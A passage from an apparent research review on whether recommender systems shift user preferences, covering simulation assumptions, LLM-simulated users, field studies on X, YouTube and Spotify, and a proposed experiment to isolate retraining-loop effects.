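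|---|---|---|
| Share of choices predicted correctly | 11% | 16% |
| Error in the Gini coefficient of all choices | 0.007 | 0.082 |
| Error in the average rank of chosen items | 0.57 places | 2.22 places |

CatBoost was better at predicting single choices but much worse at reproducing the overall pattern. It concentrated choices on too few items and exaggerated users' preference for the top of the list. This can happen with any rule that always picks the most likely option. Suppose one item gets 23% of clicks and the other 11 get 7% each. Always predicting the first item is right 23% of the time, while drawing at random from the true probabilities is right only about 11% of the time. But always predicting the first item gives it all the clicks, whereas random draws reproduce the true shares. A simulation built on the more accurate predictor could therefore show concentrated demand that its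 own choice rule had created.

The test covered one shop and replayed lists that people had seen, so it doesn't show how either rule would perform under a different recommender. It also used some information from the future, because some of the features came from a model that Hazrati and Ricci had fitted to the whole dataset, including the months the rules were supposed to predict.

### Who leaves, and how much users differ

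Many simulations keep all their users until the end, however bad the recommendations are. This assumption can change which strategy looks better. In the earlier example with drama and comedy, always showing comedy was the better long-term strategy only because users left at the first recommendation they disliked. If nobody could leave, drama would be the better choice.

Buhayh, Canel and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem*, simulate users who can move from a general recommender to one that specializes in a niche genre. Users consider switching when their running average of utility falls below 0.2. In each round, the new average is two thirds of the old one plus a third of the latest utility. If a user with an average of 0.5 starts getting recommendations worth 0.1, the average falls to 0.37, 0.28, 0.22 and then 0.18, so the user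 considers switching after four rounds. The researchers also ran the simulation with only the general recommender to show what would happen if nobody could switch. They did not simulate users quitting altogether.

How much users differ is also a modelling choice. In Aridor's model, *β* sets how much of an item's value is common to everyone, and the researchers tested values from 0 to 5. If the personal and common parts vary equally, the correlation between two users' values is 0 when *β* is 0, 0.5 when it is 1, and 0.96 when it is 5. Overlap between users rose with *β* even when each user got the best possible recommendations. A simulation can also get an average right and still misrepresent individuals. The adoption rate is 50% whether everyone takes half of their items from the recommender or half of the users take all of theirs from it and the rest take none. In the second case, however,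 the recommender determines everything that half of the users consume.

### How one line of code reversed a result

Winecoff and colleagues compared four simulations of filter bubbles that led to different conclusions about the cause. Chaney and Mansoury each attribute the problem to the algorithm's feedback loop, while Jiang and Aridor each attribute it to how users behave. Only Jiang's and Aridor's simulated users have tastes or beliefs that respond to what they consume. The four simulations also differ in how they define items, how they recommend them and what they measure, so nobody can tell which difference explains the disagreement. The one measure that two of them share, the Jaccard index, gave similar results in both.

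Chaney's measure of homogenization pairs users whom the algorithm considers similar, and the pairs change each time it retrains. When the researchers replicated Chaney's simulation, they at first assumed that the pairs should have similar *true* tastes, which stay the same throughout. The two versions differ by one line of code out of hundreds. With Chaney's pairs, the recommendation algorithms made users more alike than ideal recommendations would have, but with pairs based on true tastes, matrix factorization and content filtering made them *less* alike than ideal recommendations would have.

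Both results can be right. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same tastes, but the algorithm wrongly classes Ann with Cal, whose tastes are different. It recommends the same items to Ann and Cal and different ones to Ben. Ideal recommendations would have given Ann and Ben the same items and Cal others, so the algorithm has made Ann and Cal too similar and Ann and Ben too different. Researchers who pair users like Ann and Cal will detect the first mistake, while those who pair users like Ann and Ben will detect the second. The claim that the algorithm "homogenizes users" covers only the first.

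### Language models as users

A language model that simulates a user takes a description of that person and a list of items, and predicts what the person would do. Most simulators of this kind build their descriptions from real interaction data, according to *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026). Its criteria for judging them include whether they match both the distribution of real behaviour and people's causal responses. Data on past choices can test whether the distributions match, but can't show whether a simulated reader's taste for politics would grow as much as a real reader's after months of political stories.

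Even the simpler kind of match is often poor without further training. *Mirroring Users* (2025) argues that these simulators rely too much on what the language model learned in pretraining, and reports that fine-tuning on feedback from real users brought the simulated users' preferences significantly closer to real people's. For conversational recommenders, *SR-Agent* (2026) cites tests by Yoon and colleagues in which simulated users deviated systematically from people on tasks such as choosing items, stating preferences and giving feedback.

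Simulators often include a trait for how active a user is, which is supposed to determine only how long the user browses. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that this trait also changes what the simulated user likes, and that the error carries over into satisfaction scores. A researcher who made users more active to study heavy use could therefore change their tastes by accident.

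Simulations of feeds have particular trouble reproducing users' attention to rank. *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested simulated film viewers and found that those with a structured profile were less sensitive to the order of the list than those with only a raw history. The paper treats this as an improvement because order shouldn't affect what a user truly prefers, but order does affect what people click. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared people with language-model agents and found that, when neither could see what others had chosen, position bias was low for most of the models and higher for people. Simulated users who ignore order could therefore make a ranker look less influential than it is, even if their tastes are accurate.

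Written descriptions also leave out much of what people respond to. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* cites SimTok, a simulator used to study filter bubbles on a short-video platform. *PersonaAct* (2026) criticizes SimTok for relying on coarse text profiles and argues that text-based simulators in general miss the images and sounds that matter in short videos.

Language-model agents may also lack the stable tastes that a study of preference shift needs as a starting point. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for such agents, and found that popularity and network structure explained their behaviour better than personal preferences did. These agents weren't imitating particular people, so the result may not apply to a carefully built simulator. The paper also warns that if many such agents join platforms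 for people, recommenders trained on the mixed logs may learn less accurate profiles of human users.

### Checks on a simulation

A simulation can be informative without realistic users. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2021) argue that realistic simulated users are at least as hard to build as good recommenders. They instead use deliberately simple users to test how a recommender behaves in extreme cases. Their conclusions hold only under their assumptions about users, but readers can check how much the results depend on those assumptions.

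The most basic check is to run the simulation without a recommender. In the example of topics A and B, a reader who always picked their favourite would follow the same path as the greedy system, whether interest rises, falls or stays the same, so the recommender causes none of the change. In Aridor's simulation, the same check shows that the recommender reduces the narrowing instead of causing it.

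Running a simulation with fixed user preferences separates changes in what users see from changes in what they want. If overlap between users rises just as much when their tastes can't change, the cause is exposure or choice, and the simulation is no evidence that tastes have converged. Such a run can also reveal a recommender that performs well only by changing its users' preferences, as Curmei's recommender with momentum does.

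Researchers can usually calculate another measure from runs they have already done. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* says it is still poorly understood whether conflicting findings about diversity reflect real trade-offs, differences between domains or the way researchers measure it. If a reasonable alternative measure reverses the result, as it did in Winecoff's replication, the conclusion should name the measure it depends on.

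Researchers can test a user model by fitting it to behaviour up to some date, running it forward and comparing the results with what people did next. The fit should use no data from the later period, and the comparison should cover the quantity under study, such as concentration or overlap, as well as single choices. A model that matches behaviour well under one recommender may still not do so under another. Hazrati and Ricci list this as an open question for their own rules, and a platform would have to change its recommender to answer it.

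The last check is to vary the most important assumption over its whole plausible range. Ekstrand (2021), in *Multiversal Simulacra*, calls the result a response curve and argues that it is useful even if nobody yet knows where on the curve real users lie, because later research may find out. In the example of topics A and B, the assumption to vary is the change in interest per showing. Over ten showings, the system stays with A unless each one lowers interest by at least 0.005. Over a hundred showings, a drop of 0.0005 per showing is enough for B to catch up. Experimenters would learn from this sweep how small an effect they must be able to measure in real users before they can say which outcome to expect.

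## Evidence from live platforms

Researchers have measured what live recommenders show people, what people then consume and, less often, what they think afterwards. The closest evidence of a preference shift comes from people's stated attitudes and their choices once the recommender no longer picks for them.

### What recommenders show people

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recorded what X showed several hundred American users in 2023. Users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which shows the latest posts from accounts they follow. A browser extension captured the first 100 posts each participant would see in each feed, about 269,000 posts per feed in total.

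Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Political activists wrote 27.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 21.5% in the chronological feed, while news organizations wrote 11.3%, compared with 26.7%. Conservative posts made up 17.1%, compared with 14.6%, and liberal posts made up 33.0%, compared with 32.0%. The algorithm changed which posts people saw, but it also influences the chronological feed, because people may follow accounts that they first saw in the algorithmic feed.

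A comparison of two feeds also doesn't show whether a recommender leads people further than they would go by themselves. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, studied this with automated accounts that imitated real viewers. They selected 125 viewing histories from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Ninety-three came from a small group of heavy viewers of far-right news, and the other 32 were centrist.

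For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, one by always taking the top video in the sidebar, one by picking at random from the sidebar, and one by picking at random from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the real viewer. The gap was small for centrist viewers and widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. The paper's regression puts the gap at 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for random homepage videos, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos is 0.08. The direct comparison of the bots is easier to interpret, because the regression figures, as printed,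 are intercepts and describe a viewer who watched no centrist, right-wing or far-right videos in the first phase.

The experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues shows that blindly following YouTube's recommendations would have led viewers to more moderate videos than the ones they watched. The researchers call this gap the user's preference. But the viewers chose their videos while YouTube was recommending videos to them, and years of earlier recommendations may have helped form their tastes. The experiment can't show what they would have watched, or liked, if YouTube had never recommended anything.

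A second experiment measured how fast YouTube's recommendations adjust when a viewer's habits change. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after another 30 to 40 videos, regardless of the length of the earlier history. The homepage still showed a few after 90 videos, and it adjusted more slowly after a longer history. The model presumably responded to the viewing history it receives as input, because about 150 accounts could hardly have affected its training.

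These results apply only to YouTube after 2019, when it changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline content. The bots also watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, and the viewing records didn't include videos watched on phones.

### What people consume

Click counts exaggerate how much recommenders change consumption. According to *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015), recommenders account for roughly 10–30% of a site's activity and revenue by this measure. But someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway.

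Changes over time are just as hard to attribute. *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014) followed users of the film site MovieLens as they rated films. According to a summary by Nguyen (2014), the researchers dropped each user's first 15 ratings and the next three months, then divided the rest into blocks of ten. They measured how similar the films in each block were to one another, and compared users who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks with users who had never taken any.

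On MovieLens, both the recommendations and the films that users rated became narrower over time, but users who took recommendations narrowed less than those who ignored them. The simulation by Aridor and colleagues showed the same pattern. If variety fell by 10% among users who took recommendations and 15% among those who ignored them, a researcher who studied only the first group would blame the recommender for the 10% fall, even though the other group narrowed more. The MovieLens comparison isn't an experiment, since users chose whether to take recommendations, and those who did may have been more adventurous to begin with.

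Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) analysed about 70 billion plays by over 100 million Spotify users in July 2019 in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*. They represented each song as a vector, so that songs that often appear in the same playlists are close together. They then scored each user by the average cosine similarity between the songs the user played and the centre of those songs, so a high score means narrow listening. For the vast majority of users, the songs that Spotify's playlists and radio stations chose were less varied than the songs the users chose themselves. Users whose listening became more varied over a year also moved away from algorithmic listening.

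The researchers warn that these are associations. People might use recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they feel like exploring.

They also found that users' diversity scores in July 2018 correlated at 0.72 with their scores a month later and at 0.56 with their scores a year later, and concluded that diversity is an inherent trait. This is weak evidence against drift, because the correlation would not change if everyone's listening narrowed by the same amount. A user who switched from jazz to metal could also keep the same score, since it measures how spread out the songs are, not which songs they are.

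At every level of activity, listeners with narrow tastes were more likely to leave Spotify within a year, which by itself makes the remaining audience broader on average.

A randomized experiment avoids most of these problems. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports one on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the app. For two weeks in 2019, a shelf near the top of the home screen offered each of them ten podcasts. For the treatment group, a neural network picked the podcasts based on the user's music listening and demographic data. The control group got the ten podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

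Personalization raised the number of podcast streams per user by 28.9%. Among users who played at least one podcast, individual variety was 11.5% lower in the treatment group, measured by the entropy −Σ*s* ln *s*, where *s* is the share of a user's streams in each category. This entropy is 0 for someone who plays only comedy and 0.69 for someone who divides their streams evenly between comedy and sport. Users also became less alike. A measure of how far their mix of categories was from the group's average rose by 6.0%.

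Personalization increased the number of people who played a podcast by 36%, and these additional listeners could account for part of the fall in entropy. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast with or without personalization, and found that their entropy also fell, by 0.07. For this estimate, they assumed that age, gender and account age capture the relevant differences between these people and the rest.

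The treatment group also played 10.5% more podcasts from parts of the app that the experiment had not changed, and the entropy of those streams was 3.3% lower. The researchers take this as a sign that recommendations may affect preferences. A simpler explanation is that the shelf disappeared as soon as a user had played or followed a podcast, so a listener who liked a recommended show had to find the next episode somewhere else in the app.

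The differences between the groups shrank quickly after the two weeks, which suggests that any change in taste was small or brief. But Spotify gave the personalized shelf to all users in late May, less than a month after the test ended, so later comparisons don't show how the groups would have differed without that change. The experiment also did not test retraining, because Spotify had fixed both sets of recommendations beforehand and did not update them.

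Other studies disagree on whether recommenders raise or lower variety. Holtz and colleagues cite a 2019 field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which a recommender left individual variety the same or raised it, while reducing variety across users. This matches the diversity paradox in the simulations and is the opposite of the podcast result. The two experiments used different algorithms and comparison groups, and the 2019 experiment counted products instead of categories. *Follow the guides* (2021) found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations on a music platform can push variety in opposite directions, depending on the type of listener.

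*Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people play a larger set of music after they join Spotify, which by itself makes any two listeners more likely to have music in common. After adjusting for this, the study found that joining made listeners less alike, and increasingly so over time. But joining Spotify gives people a huge catalogue as well as a recommender, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

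### What people think

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that imitated YouTube. They varied how partisan the recommended videos were, then surveyed participants' views, and detected no polarizing effect on attitudes. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before the survey, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The result is good evidence against a large immediate effect, but the experiments did not test the effect of watching such videos for months.

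Gauthier and colleagues tested a longer exposure by paying X users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The final survey was completed by 4,965 users. About a quarter of them had used the chronological feed before the experiment and the rest had used the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The table gives these effects in percentage points, relative to users who stayed on their original feed.

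| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. Switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people supported or on their hostility towards the other side.

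Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry partly by the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear after a user turned the algorithm off. In a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would be 9 percentage points higher for these users than for those who had never switched.

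During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarization. The algorithm may have already influenced people before the experiment began, and removing it might not have undone that influence.

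The experiment on X is the strongest evidence here that a live feed can change what people endorse, but it doesn't establish a lasting preference shift. Participants took the final survey while still on their assigned feeds, and nobody surveyed those newly switched to the algorithmic feed again after they left it. Users who switched off the algorithmic feed are an imperfect substitute because they had chosen it, or kept it as the default, before the study. Adjusting for demographic differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the two groups may have differed in unobserved traits, such as a desire for control.

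The experiment also tested the algorithm only as a whole, so the results don't show how much of the conservative tilt came from ranking by predicted engagement and how much from other design decisions. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

Gauthier and colleagues cite two other interventions that changed political attitudes. In an independent experiment on X, a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed, which affected people's feelings towards the other party. In a 2018 study, leaving Facebook reduced polarization. These results show that what people see on social media can affect their attitudes fairly quickly, but they do not show that an engagement ranker normally has the same effect.

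### What a few weeks can miss

A null result limits how large the effect could have been during the experiment. For the index of political attitudes on X, the confidence interval for switching on ran from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations. An experiment with that precision has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations.

Suppose a feed moves its users by 0.01 standard deviations a month. After seven weeks the effect is 0.016, and the experiment would need more than 50 times as many participants to detect it reliably. If the drift continued at the same rate for five years, it would reach 0.6, five times the effect that Gauthier and colleagues found. But people may resist or reach a limit, as they do in several of the models of changing tastes, or the effect may fade, as it did on Spotify. Seven weeks of data can't distinguish these possibilities.

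The University of St. Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift quickly, while deeper political identities take much longer to change than the several weeks an experiment lasts. Companies can keep holdout groups for years, but they mostly measure activity and retention.

### One user's feed and everyone's model

Even a long experiment of this kind would leave out most of the retraining loop. If 5,000 people on a platform with 250 million users take part, they make up 0.002% of the audience. If their click rate on political stories rises from 20% to 33%, the platform's average click rate on those stories rises by less than 0.0003 percentage points, and the next model will be practically the same as it would have been without the experiment.

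Participants still experience part of the loop. The ranker uses each user's recent history, so if someone starts clicking on politics, their own feed soon changes, as the YouTube bots' recommendations did. But the model's parameters, which determine what it predicts from that history, depend on everyone's clicks. Both groups in the experiment also share any effects that years of retraining have already had on the model, so comparing the groups can't reveal those effects.

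None of the field studies described here varied how often a platform retrained its model or whose responses it learned from. The YouTube Music experiment came closest, by disturbing the scores of a ranker that kept learning, but it had no frozen ranker for comparison and didn't measure users' tastes. *X-split Argus* compared a frozen model with a production system, but only to see how fast its advantage faded.

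These studies also don't show that any company selected a production system because it shifted users' preferences. Such selection could explain a conservative shift among X users, but so could a side effect of ranking by engagement or a deliberate choice by the company. Someone may have tested either claim, since these are only some of the published studies and platforms run many tests that they never publish.

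### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A platform could test the effect of retraining by randomly assigning users to three groups, each with its own rankers, for a year. All the rankers would start from the same model and use each user's latest history.

- **Frozen.** The parameters never change.
- **Own data.** Engineers retrain the ranker every day on its own users' responses.
- **Outside data.** Engineers retrain the ranker just as often, on equally many responses from a separate set of users who get random recommendations.

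The frozen group alone isn't a sufficient comparison, because a frozen ranker also misses new items and trends. The group with outside data gets a ranker that is just as up to date but doesn't learn from responses to its own recommendations. A difference between this group and the one with its own data would therefore be evidence that the loop has an effect.

Each group would need several separately trained rankers, each with its own users. Copies of the same design can diverge by chance when they learn from separate logs, as they did in Si's simulation, so analysts should treat each ranker as one observation. With ten rankers per group, the sample size for estimating the effect of retraining is ten per group, even if each ranker serves a million people.

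To measure tastes, the platform would fill about 1% of positions in every group with random items from the same pool and keep the responses out of the rankers' training data. Users in every group would then respond to comparable items that their ranker did not pick. Engineers could also check a ranker's estimates by comparing its predicted click rates for these items with the actual ones. Detecting a difference between click rates of 20% and 21% takes about 26,000 showings per group if the responses are independent, and more in practice because responses from the same user, or from users of the same ranker, are correlated.

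Clicks in the random slice still depend on the rest of the feed. A reader who has just seen ten political stories may skip the eleventh without having lost interest in politics. The researchers would therefore also survey a random sample of participants before the experiment and every few months during it, including those who had since left the platform. After the year, they would give all groups the same feed of random items for six months and keep measuring. The table shows the results to expect if the loop affects only one thing at a time.

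| What the loop changes | Random slice during the year | Surveys, including people who left | Random slice after the rankers are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the feed shows | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Temporary habits or boredom | Difference | Possibly a difference | Difference fades |
| Who stays on the platform | Difference | No difference | Difference remains |
| What users want | Difference | Difference | Difference remains |

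A lasting difference in both the surveys and the random slice would show that the loop had shifted preferences, but not that anyone had selected the rankers for shifting them. To test for selection, the platform could build 20 versions of a ranker, run each on its own users for three months and then choose a winner in two ways. The first would pick the version with the most clicks from the users it had served for three months. The second would pick the version with the most clicks in a short test on new users who had never used any of the versions, so that no version got credit for changing its earlier users.

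The researchers would then give each winner to a new group of users and measure how much those users' preferences shifted. If winners chosen on their own users repeatedly caused larger shifts than similarly accurate winners chosen on new users, the launch rule would be selecting for changes in preferences. One pair of winners could differ by chance, so the platform would have to repeat the whole procedure with many batches of rankers.

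Neither experiment would fully capture how creators respond, because the same creators would be making videos or posts for all the groups. Assigning whole countries to different rankers would capture more of that response, but few platforms operate in enough separate markets to measure it with much precision.
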